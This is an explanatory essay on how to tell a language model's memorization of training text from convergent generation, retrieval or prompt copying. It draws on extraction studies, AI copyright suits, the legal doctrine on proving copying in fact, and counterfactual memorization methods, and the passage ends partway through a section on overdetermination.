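# Standards of Evidence for Telling Model Memorization from Independent Generation

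## Four explanations for a match between an output and an existing work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, sometimes produce text that already exists elsewhere, such as a paragraph of a novel or a few sentences of a news article. Image generators do the same with pictures. People usually suspect memorization, which means that the model encodes information about a specific training text strongly enough to give that text an unusually high probability. But other causes can produce the same words, and someone who sees only the output often cannot tell which cause was responsible. Copyright suits can depend on the cause, and so can judgments about whether a model worked out a proof or repeated one.

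A lawsuit by the Authors Guild and a group of novelists against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supplies a concrete match. The plaintiffs' expert gave OpenAI's models passages from the novelists' books and told the models to continue word for word. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the longest unbroken run he obtained was 1,899 words of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, after more than 5.3 million prompts. Nobody could seriously put 1,899 consecutive words down to luck. But suppose a chatbot's reply contained one paragraph of the novel, or one sentence. Four explanations would be open:

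1. The model memorized this work.
2. The model memorized another source of the same passage, such as a review that quotes it.
3. The model predicted the passage from its general knowledge of language and the world.
4. The passage was in the model's input, either in the user's prompt or in a web page that the system had just retrieved.

### How a model gives a passage a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same output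 every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies. The chosen token is added to the input, and the process repeats.

The probability of a whole passage comes from multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The dog barked at the" a model gives "old" a probability of 0.10, then "grey" 0.05 once "old" is in place, then "cat" 0.40. The generation probability of "old grey cat", the probability that the model produces exactly that sequence after that prompt, is

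0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.002,

or one in 500. Now suppose the same words opened a famous children's book that the model had memorized. The three probabilities might be 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and their product is about 0.92. Every further token multiplies in another number below one, so a long passage ends up with a tiny probability unless the model is nearly certain at almost every step. Fifty tokens at 90% each come to only about 0.5%, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out.

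Training sets these numbers. At each step the training program takes an excerpt, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's parameters to narrow the gap. The size of the gap is the training loss. In its standard form, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the losses on a passage add up to the negative logarithm of its generation probability under plain sampling. For "old grey cat" the total is about 6.2 in the ordinary case and 0.08 in the memorized one. A low total loss on a text is therefore equivalent to a high generation probability. Neither number alone distinguishes a memorized text from one that is merely easy to predict.

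### The four explanations in practice

The clearest cases of memorization are long matches. Lemley and Cooper describe giving Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable Meta model, a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. It is very unlikely to have pieced that text together, in order, from quotations in reviews.

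A model can reproduce short passages of a book without having been trained on the whole book. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They moved through the book in small steps, gave the model a stretch of text at each step, and computed the probability that it would generate the next 50 tokens. They counted a probability of at least 0.1% as extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce a memorized training text. Four small areas of the book met this threshold. One contained verses from the King James Bible, and another contained a quotation from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Both texts are widely available online, and Phi 4 very probably memorized them from there.

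Phi 4 did not train on Coates's book, so the book is easy to rule out as a source of its output. Llama 3.1 did train on the book, and it gives the same passages high probabilities. An investigator who found the Obama quotation in Llama's output might well name Coates as the source, even though copies of the speech elsewhere would have been enough. That would be a false attribution, which means naming a training text as the source of an output that the model would have produced without that text.

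Overlaps of this kind are common because training corpora contain many near-duplicates, texts that differ only slightly from one another. News sites run the same agency story, reviewers quote the same lines of a novel, and publishers print nearly the same copyright notice in every book. OpenAI says that an often-quoted book passage may appear in training data hundreds of times, from different sources, and that this repetition makes memorization far more likely. The company says it has removed duplicates from its training data since at least 2019. It added "fuzzy" matching for GPT-3, to catch copies that are close but not exact, and later a search for repeated phrases such as long quotations in book reviews.

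"Another source" also covers two different situations. A review that quotes Martin contains his words, so a model that memorized the review has indirectly memorized part of the novel, and the author may still have largely the same complaint. Obama's speech came before Coates's book and owes nothing to it, so if the model drew on the speech, the book played no part in the match.

A model can produce a short match to a work without having trained on any copy of it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It succeeded on 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.84% of comparable control passages known to be absent from that data. The successes on the control passages are convergent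 generation, in which the output matches an existing work without depending on the work or on a copy of it.

Prediction may explain a stock phrase in a chatbot's reply, but not a long match in ordinary prose, such as a distinctive paragraph. The earlier study of books tested Llama models on a novel published in 2025, after their training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no 50-token passage had a generation probability as high as 10⁻¹³ percent.

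The remaining possibility is that the passage was in the input. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 sequences from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it reproduced both groups at the same rate. Less obviously, retrieval can also put a passage in the input. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, ChatGPT's browsing function turns a question into a search query, gets links and snippets from Microsoft's Bing, selects pages that look relevant, requests their text and writes an answer from it. A sentence copied from such a page looks the same as a memorized one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, gives a disputed example from CNN's May 2026 complaint against the search company Perplexity, which alleges that a browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article.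 This is the easiest explanation for the company running the system to check, since its logs can show what was in the input. Outsiders usually don't have such a record.

The length of the 1,899-word match with *A Game of Thrones* rules out prediction. The prompts contained passages from the books, but the task was to supply the text that followed. The remaining possible sources are the novel itself or other copies of its text. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained some of its models on one or more of the plaintiffs' books.

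### Four claims that people run together

People arguing about a match often confuse four claims: that the work was in the training data, that the model memorized it, that this output came from the work, and that the output infringes copyright. Each of the first three can be true while the claim after it is false.

Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but there is little evidence that the model memorized it. When Lemley and Cooper supplied the novel's first few sentences, Llama 3.1 70B continued with a different story, although it used the names of Kadrey's characters. Across the models in the study of books, less than 0.4% of the novel was extractable. These results do not rule out memorization, because another prompt might extract the text.

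Even a work's presence in the training data can be disputed. The news publishers suing OpenAI list more than 10.8 million articles, but OpenAI argues, according to PPC Land, that the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of them in the training data. It can also be unclear what counts as presence. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models completing a text word for word even though the training data shared no n-gram (a run of *n* consecutive tokens, for a chosen *n*) with it. For this sort of reason, Cooper and colleagues count a text as part of the training data if the data contained a near-duplicate of it.

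A model can also have memorized a work without that memorization causing the match. For example, when a prompt includes a line from *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and tells ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT does so exactly. It may well have memorized the line, but it didn't need to, because it can also repeat unpublished prose that is included in a prompt.

An output that came from an existing work does not always infringe its copyright. Llama 1 trained on *The Great Gatsby*, and its 30-billion-parameter version continues one quotation from the novel word for word about 35% of the time. The novel's United States copyright expired in 2021, so copying it there does not infringe. For newer works, fair use permits some copying. Infringement also does not require memorization, since a system can copy an article it has just retrieved. Courts call the claim that an output came from a work "copying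 in fact". With human authors, judges usually infer it from access (a reasonable opportunity to have seen the work) together with probative similarity (resemblance of a kind that suggests copying).

### How much a positive result proves

A statistical test of any of the first three claims begins with a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the test could reject, such as that the model never saw the text. The false-positive rate is how often the test indicates copying, memorization or membership in the training data when there was none. If an investigator treated an exact ten-token continuation as a sign that a Wikipedia passage was in OLMo's training data, the false-positive rate would be 1.84%, the rate measured on the controls.

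The ten-token test produces a match only 7.54% of the time when the passage was in the training data, and 1.84% of the time under the rival explanation. The low second rate does not by itself make a match strong evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates. This likelihood ratio is 7.54 / 1.84, or about 4. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the passage was in the training data by about four, which is useful but far from conclusive.

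The ratio compares two particular explanations, so the strength of the evidence depends on which two are compared. Phi 4's high probability for the Obama quotation is strong evidence against unaided prediction. It would barely help show whether the model had memorized the quotation from Coates or from a news site, because the ratio for those two explanations would be close to 1.

The last ingredient is the base rate, the share of suspected cases that are real before anyone runs the test. Odds after the test equal odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Take a test that catches 80% of real cases at a 1% false-positive rate, which gives a ratio of 80, and apply it to 100,000 suspected cases:

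| | Half of the cases are real | One in 1,000 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 50,000 | 100 |
| Real cases the test flags | 40,000 | 80 |
| Innocent cases the test flags | 500 | 999 |
| Share of flagged cases that are real | about 99% | about 7% |

Both columns use the same test, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In the right-hand column, a flagged case has about a 93% chance of being innocent, so the false-positive rate should not be read as that chance.

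How a case came up determines which column is closer to a real dispute. In ordinary use, matches seem to be rarer than assumed in either column. OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the 212 books in the authors' suit and found 14 exact or near-exact reproductions, while the plaintiffs found 31 in an overlapping sample of 108 million. These figures are disputed. In The New York Times' *Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the news publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, alleging that the company failed to preserve its output logs.

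Even if the 14 were real cases of memorization, and the only ones, running the 80% test on all 20 million conversations would flag about 11 of them, along with some 200,000 conversations without memorization. Memorization would have to be more than ten thousand times as common before a flagged conversation was more likely than not to contain it. An expert who prompts a model with the opening of a book known to be in its training data starts from a much higher base rate, and a match of several hundred words has a likelihood ratio far above 80.

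## How copyright law infers copying by human authors

Judges had to explain matches between works long before computers produced any. They cannot observe what a songwriter would have written if the earlier song had never existed. They usually have two works, some history of who could have heard what, and a defendant who denies copying. American judges decide from this evidence whether copying occurred, using a method that goes back to *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 appeal in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of taking several of his tunes.

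### The steps of the American test

Balganesh (2016) recounts in *The Questionable Origins of the Copyright Infringement Analysis* that Judge Jerome Frank split the analysis in that case into two parts. The first, copying in fact, is whether the defendant took anything from the plaintiff's work, and it is the only part that concerns where a match came from. The second, improper appropriation, is whether the defendant took enough protected expression to break the law.

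A defendant who arrived at the same expression without using the plaintiff's work has a complete defence, however close the match. In an extreme example from 1936, Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but somehow composed it anew would also be an author and could copyright the poem (quoted in Buccafusco, 2023, *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation*).

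Plaintiffs rarely have an admission or an eyewitness, so they usually prove copying in fact by combining access with probative similarity. To prove access, a plaintiff must show a reasonable possibility, not just a "bare" one, that the defendant encountered the work. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hollywood, a plaintiff can do this by tracing a chain of events from the work to the defendant or by showing that the work circulated widely.

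Any resemblance that suggests copying counts toward probative similarity. Judge Nguyen (2025), in *Biani v. Showtime Networks, Inc.*, explained that this includes resemblance in features that copyright does not protect, such as ideas and stock elements of a genre. Courts filter out those features only when they decide whether the appropriation was improper. This makes sense because a shared fact can be evidence of copying even though anyone may copy facts.

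Without evidence of access, the plaintiff must show striking similarity, a resemblance so close that independent creation is virtually impossible. *Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022) describes this as inferring from the resemblance that the defendant must have had access, and then inferring copying from the access and resemblance together. The defendant can still rebut these inferences. If the plaintiff admits to having kept the work locked away, no degree of similarity is enough.

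The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *17.17 Copying*, lets a plaintiff prove copying by showing either access plus "substantial similarities" to original elements of the work, or striking similarity. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. In a supplementary version, for cases where the defendant has offered another explanation, proof by either route creates a presumption of copying, and the defendant must show that the other explanation is more likely. The court's commentary cites a 1971 case about jewelled pins in which the defendants had access and the resemblance was obvious, but the trial judge found that they had made their pin independently.

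The instruction doesn't fit well with Nguyen's account. It uses the test for improper appropriation, substantial similarity to *original* elements, as part of the proof of copying. A juror who followed it literally might disregard a shared fact that suggests copying. Nguyen acknowledged that some of the court's earlier cases had confused the two questions.

### Shared errors

The strength of evidence for copying depends more on the kind of resemblance than on the amount. In an 1847 treatise that Balganesh and Menell quote, George Ticknor Curtis ranked the same inaccuracies in two books as the strongest proof of copying short of direct evidence. Two people who independently compile accurate street directories will print many of the same addresses because they are recording the same facts, but they have no similar reason to misspell the same name in the same way. Shared correct entries are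 likely whether or not anyone copied, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio is higher for a shared mistake, which is unlikely without copying.

Buccafusco and Tushnet (2023), in the *Houston Law Review* article *Of Bass Notes and Base Rates*, use two mannequin heads to illustrate which similarities suggest copying. Similar eyes, noses and mouths prove little, since everyone who sculpts a woman's face works from the same anatomy. But the plaintiff's head had two hairlines because its makers had first put the hairline in the wrong place, and the defendant's head had two as well. Real people have only one hairline, and a sculptor working independently would have no reason to add a second.

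A shared error does not by itself show who copied whom. Two directories can have the same misspelling because both copied it from a third. The hairline is better evidence than most shared errors because it is known to have arisen while the plaintiff was making its own product. Publishers create the same kind of evidence when they plant errors in maps and directories.

### Selle v. Gibb and Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs

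Songs rarely contain a single odd detail that points clearly to copying. In *Selle v. Gibb*, Ronald Selle claimed that the Bee Gees had taken "How Deep Is Your Love" from his song "Let It End". He had played it a few times around Chicago and sent it to some publishers, but nobody had published or broadcast it. His expert, the music professor Arrand Parsons, testified that the two songs were too similar for anyone to have written them independently. Parsons also said that he knew of no other two songs by different composers with as many striking similarities. The Bee Gees called no expert, and the jury found against them.

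The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, agreed in 1984. Selle could only speculate about how his song had reached the Bee Gees, who had witnesses and a work tape of them composing their own song in France. Parsons had told the jury very little about songs other than the two at issue, and he had not shown that their shared features were unusual for popular music, in which short songs build on simple repeated themes. He also had not ruled out a common source.

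Judges have since disagreed about what the decision requires. On one reading, a plaintiff always needs some evidence of access, even when the similarity is striking. The Seventh Circuit later explained its decision in Selle's case more narrowly in *Ty v. GMA Accessories* (1997), saying it had been concerned that two works can be identical because both copy something in the public domain. Judge Richard Posner wrote in that opinion that a sufficiently close similarity is itself evidence of access.

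Unlike the defendants in Selle's case, George Harrison accepted that he had heard the song he was accused of copying. "He's So Fine", recorded by the Chiffons, had topped the American chart in 1963 and had also been a hit in Britain. In *Bright Tunes Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1976), Judge Richard Owen compared it with Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat one short motif and then a second one. Either motif alone was ordinary, but Owen considered the sequence highly unusual, and both songs had the same grace note in the same place. He concluded that Harrison had copied the song subconsciously rather than on purpose, and held that this was still infringement. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1983.

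The doctrine of subconscious copying is reasonable as an account of causation. People do reproduce tunes they have forgotten hearing, and a tune can shape a new song without the writer noticing. But the doctrine makes an honest denial nearly useless as evidence, because a subconscious copier would deny copying as sincerely as an innocent writer.

Buccafusco goes much further. He argues that writers often cannot tell whether they forgot a song entirely or drew on a trace of it, and that outsiders never can, so courts are "chasing phantoms". He also objects that the law treats plaintiffs and defendants unequally. A plaintiff who registers a work gets a presumption of originality, although nobody has meaningfully examined where the work came from, while a defendant who probably encountered that work at some point can face a jury as soon as the similarities make copying possible. His milder remedies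 are to treat both sides' claims of originality with the same suspicion and to abandon the doctrine of subconscious copying. His radical remedy is to drop independent creation altogether and ask only whether the later work is different enough from the earlier one.

The complaint about unequal treatment is hard to answer, but the claim that independent creation is unknowable goes too far. Selle's song had hardly left Chicago, and a writer who finished a song before another one existed plainly did not copy it. The hard cases are those where exposure is likely and the match is modest. Buccafusco's radical remedy could make people liable for resembling works they had never encountered, unless limits on the scope of copyright or on damages protected them, as he thinks they could.

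### The dispute over the inverse ratio rule

If access and similarity are both evidence of copying, more of one might make up for less of the other. Many courts have accepted this principle, called the "inverse ratio rule". The Supreme Court of California stated in 1950 that a plaintiff needs to show less similarity when the evidence of access is strong, and more when it is uncertain.

The Ninth Circuit abandoned the rule in 2020, in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*. The plaintiff alleged that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" was copied from "Taurus", an instrumental by the band Spirit. A jury had found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the two pieces were not substantially similar, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The court objected that the rule was confusing and unfairly favoured popular works, which are the easiest to encounter. It also thought that streaming had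 made proof of access much less meaningful, since a plaintiff might establish access just by showing that a work was available on demand.

Balganesh and Menell reply that the court rejected ordinary reasoning from circumstantial evidence. If a defendant belonged to a library that owned the plaintiff's book, that membership is weak evidence of access, and only extensive similarity could make up for it. A smaller resemblance becomes significant evidence of copying if the library's records show that the defendant borrowed the book.

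Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 songwriters who know a particular song will copy a passage from it. Suppose also that copying always produces a certain resemblance, while independent writing produces it once in 1,000 cases. The likelihood ratio in favor of copying is then 1,000.

| | Chance of having heard the song | Chance of copying before comparing the songs | Chance of copying given the resemblance |
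|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter A | certain | 1 in 100 | about 91% |
| Songwriter B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |

The resemblance is the same in both rows. To bring B's figure up to A's, the plaintiff would need a resemblance about a hundred times less likely to arise independently. This is the inverse ratio rule, which follows from multiplying odds by likelihood ratios.

By the same arithmetic, a plaintiff who proves access must still show similarity, because even certain access leaves songwriter A at one chance in 100. Judge Charles Clark had objected in *Arc Music v. Lee* (1961) that the logical outcome of the rule was to make similarity unnecessary once a plaintiff had proved access. Similarity has no such limit, so it can make up for weak evidence of access, but not for proof that access was impossible, because B's starting chance would then be zero.

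*Skidmore*'s criticism applied better to the Ninth Circuit's own version of the rule. In *Krofft*, a 1977 case against McDonald's, that court had let strong evidence of access reduce the similarity needed to prove improper appropriation. This was a mistake, as Balganesh and Menell agree. A songwriter who has heard a song fifty times is more likely to have copied it, but the number of hearings doesn't show how much the songwriter took.

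The worry about popular works is also partly justified. Nearly every songwriter has heard the biggest hits, and nearly all of them have written songs without copying those hits. Even when access is certain, then, the starting chance of copying is low, and a jury told that strong access reduces the similarity required could easily require too little. Streaming creates the opposite problem, because a work that is merely available has probably never reached the defendant. Judge Irving Kaufman dealt sensibly with weak evidence of access in *Morse v. Fields* (1954). He found only a "bare opportunity to copy", refused to lower the bar for similarity, and traced the resemblances to a common source.

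Balganesh and Menell are right about the logic, and the Ninth Circuit still follows it in the extreme case, where it accepts striking similarity in place of proof of access. In *Woodland v. Hill*, Judge Lee (2025) left open whether strong similarity can still reduce the proof of access that a plaintiff needs.

The rule doesn't specify how much evidence of access makes up for a given lack of similarity. Balganesh and Menell speak of works that are 10%, 70% or 85% similar, but a percentage is uninformative without knowing how often independent works reach it. One shared misprint can be stronger evidence of copying than pages of shared convention. Their formula for the likelihood ratio correctly uses the probability of the evidence if copying occurred, but their text calls this the probability of copying given the evidence. Buccafusco and Tushnet warn against this confusion and offer it as one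 reason people find striking similarity so persuasive as proof of copying.

### What experts can say about the probability of copying

When an expert testifies that a resemblance could only have come from copying, the claim depends on how often such resemblances arise without copying. Buccafusco and Tushnet argue that nobody knows how often they do, and one of their examples is the 1988 appeal *Gaste v. Kaiserman*. The plaintiff said that the 1970s hit "Feelings" came from "Pour Toi", his song for an unsuccessful French film of 1956. His expert pointed out that both songs had an unusual way of changing key, an "evaded resolution", at the same place, and he had never seen it in any other composition. The jury found infringement and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The detail works rather like a shared error, but the evidence that it was rare came from one expert's memory of the music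 he knew.

Walter Everett, a musicologist who supported a suit over Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud", examined more than 6,000 songs from 1955 to 1975 and found only a handful with the features he considered most distinctive in Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On". Since Sheeran's song had them all, he inferred "knowing, willful infringement". But one can choose the features after listening to both songs, and any two songs described in enough detail will share some combination that no other song in the sample has. In a separate suit over the same pair of songs, a jury decided in 2023 that Sheeran had created his song independently.

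Buccafusco and Tushnet argue that, for a sound estimate, an expert would first have to measure how often two songs share any sequence of the same kind, say six notes, not just how often the particular sequence at issue occurs. Composers favour some notes after others, so chance matches are more common than a count of all possible sequences would suggest. Streaming catalogues might make this measurement possible, although services receive as many as 120,000 new songs a day. The expert would then have to find out what share of the matches came from copying, which is harder. Songwriting credits are a poor guide, because musicians sometimes grant them to settle a dispute while denying that they copied anything.

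Buccafusco and Tushnet conclude that judges should use Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, to stop musicologists from testifying about the probability of copying. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. Experts could still point out similarities and differences and say how common a musical device is. If two poems of a thousand words each are identical, jurors can see without an expert's help that one poet copied.

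This seems right. An expert with a good corpus could estimate the rate of independent matches, which is one half of a likelihood ratio, without claiming to know how likely copying was in this case. But excluding the expert's conclusion will not stop jurors from reaching it themselves. A reviewer of the article for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend scholarship, recalls a musicologist who played a clip of a famous track, then a similar clip from an older, obscure one, and stared wide-eyed at the audience. Everyone understood him to mean copying. Judges can also misjudge probabilities. In an experiment that Buccafusco and Tushnet cite, judges received figures that implied about an 8% chance that an accident was due to negligence, and about 40% of them put the chance between 76% and 100%.

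### Recent decisions on access and striking similarity

Two Ninth Circuit decisions issued within two weeks of each other in 2025 show how much the test depends on what judges know about the background. Anna Biani alleged that the television series *Penny Dreadful* had copied characters she wrote for an online role-playing forum set in Victorian London. On appeal she did not dispute that she lacked evidence of access, so she had to show striking similarity. Her strongest evidence was that she had named the actress Eva Green as the likeness of her witch Charlotte three years before Green played the series' witch.

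Nguyen called striking similarity "a high bar" and found that the characters differed more than they resembled each other. Green had already played a witch in *The Golden Compass*, a well-publicised film that came out before either work, so Biani and the producers could both have got the idea from it. A court that didn't know about the film might have taken the resemblance as evidence of copying.

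*Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press* concerned two hymns, Vincent Ambrosetti's "Emmanuel" and Bernadette Farrell's "Christ Be Our Light". Judge Smith (2025) found enough evidence of access for a trial. Farrell had attended a convention of church musicians at which Ambrosetti performed his song, and her publisher, whom she later married, had attended another. A regional convention drew about 1,000 people and a national one 4,000 to 5,000. Publishers held their showcases at the same time in separate rooms, and Farrell denied going to Ambrosetti's, but Smith left it to a jury to decide whether to believe her. He also thought that a song need only saturate the relevant market for access to be inferred, and the market here was small.

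The question of striking similarity also went to trial, largely because of evidence from the plaintiff's musicologist, Lawrence Ferrara. He had listed 23 similarities and said that in his experience two melodies rarely match at such length. Smith added that jurors could read the differences between the hymns as deliberate changes by a copier. But if differences always count as evidence of copying, as similarities do, nothing in the music can favour the defendant. A difference is evidence of copying only if copiers are more likely to produce it than independent composers are.

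At the trial in March 2026, an advisory jury sided unanimously with the defendants, according to the publisher itself (OCP, 2026). The judge agreed. Loeb & Loeb's *Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press* (2026) reports that the court found Ferrara's analysis unreliable because it included commonplace building blocks of music and counted the same elements two or three times. A list of 23 similarities is weak evidence if many of them repeat one another. The judge assumed that Farrell had access and ruled that the hymns were not substantially similar, so the court never decided whether she had copied anything.

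English judges ask much the same questions but treat the burden of proof differently. In England, too, similarity together with access can support an inference of copying, and the copying may be subconscious. In *Sheeran v Chokri* (2022), Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue alleged that the "Oh I" hook in Sheeran's "Shape of You" came from their song "Oh Why". Mr Justice Zacaroli held that the legal burden of proving copying stayed with them, so Sheeran did not have to disprove it. He weighed all the evidence together, including how the hook had developed during the writing session. The shared phrase was short and used the opening notes of a very common scale, and the claim that Sheeran had ever heard "Oh Why" was only speculation. Zacaroli found that Sheeran had not copied the hook, either deliberately or subconsciously.

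The difference matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. An American jury that applies the presumption must then find copying, while an English judge must find that the claimant has not proved it.

### Common sources, genre conventions and online availability

The most direct way to attribute copying falsely is to overlook a common source. Lana Del Rey's "Get Free" sounds like Radiohead's "Creep", but "Creep" sounds like an older Hollies song, "The Air That I Breathe", whose writers now own a substantial part of the copyright in "Creep". A listener who knows only the first two songs will name Radiohead as the source, when Del Rey could have drawn on the Hollies or on neither. Comparing two works cannot reveal a third that both drew on, so the defendant usually has to find it.

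Genre conventions cause a subtler error, because the shared material may not come from any single earlier work. In one suit over Dua Lipa's "Levitating", a New York judge found no plausible allegation of access but let the case proceed in 2023 on the alleged striking similarity of a repetitive rhythm and a melody. Buccafusco and Tushnet object that fragments like these cannot support an inference of copying. In a separate suit over the same song, a music theorist had identified the disputed rhythm as the Charleston, which is about a century old. The judge in the New York case ruled for Lipa in 2025, holding that copyright did not protect the elements the songs shared.

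The newest risk is that courts will treat a work as seen because it was online. In *Gray v. Perry*, a Christian rapper's song had about 1.4 million views on YouTube and more than 2.5 million plays on MySpace. A judge ruled that a jury could infer from these numbers that Katy Perry and her co-writers had an opportunity to hear it. The jury found infringement, but the courts later overturned the verdict because copyright did not protect the eight-note figure in dispute. Other judges have been stricter. The New York State Bar Association's *Proving Copyright Access in an On-Demand World* (2023) describes an artist who sued over a banana taped to a wall. He could show only that his own version had appeared in one Facebook post, one YouTube video and one blog post, and he lost.

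*Woodland v. Hill* applied the stricter view to social media. Rodney Woodland, a model, said that the musician Lil Nas X had copied the poses in twelve of his Instagram photographs, none of which had more than 75 likes. He argued that Instagram's algorithm would have recommended them to a user who posted similar pictures. The court answered that, according to Instagram's own documents, recommendations depended on the accounts a user follows and the posts he interacts with, and that Woodland had alleged no relevant activity of that kind. Because the platform had more than a billion users, the fact that both men used it was very weak evidence that Lil Nas X had seen the photographs.

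Woodland also argued that twelve matches were more suspicious than one. Lee rejected this as a matter of logic, but twelve independent coincidences would be much less likely than one and could be strong evidence of copying. Here, though, the photographs all belonged to one genre, semi-nude posing, which has a limited number of poses, so a second match was not very surprising after the first. Anyone comparing two long series of such pictures can also select only the pairs that match.

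## Counterfactual memorization: would the output exist without the text?

Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model reproduces or predicts a text when that text was in its training data than when it was not. A developer can remove the text from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and check whether the new model still produces it. No equivalent experiment is possible for a human songwriter, so nobody can find out what George Harrison would have written if he had never heard "He's So Fine".

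### The definition and how researchers estimate it

The measure comes from work on image classifiers, models that assign labels to pictures. For each picture, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) takes the probability that a model trained on the full dataset gives the recorded label and subtracts the probability that a model trained without that picture does. A photograph of a cat wrongly labelled "truck" would get a high score, because a model will hardly ever call it a truck unless it trained on that mistake.

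Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x), where S does not contain x]

Here x is the text, S is a random subset of the training data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well that model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct. E is the average over many subsets and training runs.

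Leaving out one example at a time is impractical because, with 50,000 pictures, reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take around five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the pictures. Each model served as a "with" model for the pictures in its subset and as a "without" model for all the others, so one set of models gave scores for the whole collection. They trained 4,000 models on each of two small collections, and their formula implies a typical error of at most about 0.035.

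Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models per collection of documents, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. The calculation is the same with six models and invented accuracies:

| | Accuracy of each model on the text | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the text | 0.62, 0.71, 0.80 | 0.71 |
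| Trained without it | 0.38, 0.29, 0.44 | 0.37 |

The text's score is 0.71 − 0.37 = 0.34. Someone who trained only one model of each kind could have got a score anywhere from 0.18 to 0.51. In the real data, a news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. An automated notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection contained other notices that differed in little more than the company and the prices.

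### Why this comes closest to "derived from"

Counterfactual memorization separates memorization from ordinary prediction by subtracting a model's performance on a text when trained without it from its performance when trained with it. *TRAP* (2026) explains that this cancels out what the model would have learned about the text from the rest of the data, leaving the effect of including the text itself. The control is the same text, so the comparison doesn't depend on a different text being similar enough, as it would with a matched control.

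A modest score can correspond to an enormous difference in how likely a model is to produce a passage. Suppose models trained with a 50-token passage give each of its tokens a probability of 0.95, and models trained without it give each token 0.75. The probability of generating the whole passage is about 8% in the first case and less than one in a million in the second.

Researchers can also measure how removing one training document changes predictions of a different text, such as a model's output. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence. In one case, training on a Reuters article about archaeologists in Israel raised accuracy by 38 percentage points on a copy of the article outside the training data.

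A model can depend on a document without copying its expression. If only one document gives the date of an obscure battle, a model that states the date in different words still depends on that document. The counterfactual test can establish the causal link, but someone still has to compare the wording to determine whether the model copied the expression.

### Cost and variation between training runs

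Developers almost never run this test on the largest models because it would take hundreds of new training runs, which would cost far more than training the original model. Outsiders don't have the data or the computers to run it. Testing a smaller model is a poor substitute because larger models memorize more.

Retraining only one model would take less compute, but training is partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models, because the starting parameters and the grouping of the training examples vary. An estimate from one pair of models is therefore right on average but noisy. One pair would probably be enough for a match as long as the 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, because the difference in probability should be much larger than the variation between runs. Short matches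 and small effects need many models.

Averaging over many training runs shows how a new model would tend to behave without the text, but a court wants to know about the model the defendant released. *MAGIC* (2025) makes this distinction and proposes holding the randomness of training fixed, so that only the data changes. Other researchers approximate retraining with mathematical methods such as influence functions.

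### Overdetermination: when removing one copy changes nothing

Suppose a famous speech appears in a thousand documents. A model trained without one of them still learns the speech from the other 999, so each document scores close to zero. The scores don't identify a source, even though the model has plainly memorized the speech. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient, so removing any one makes no difference. Training on random subsets doesn't help, because a random quarter of the data will contain about 250 copies.

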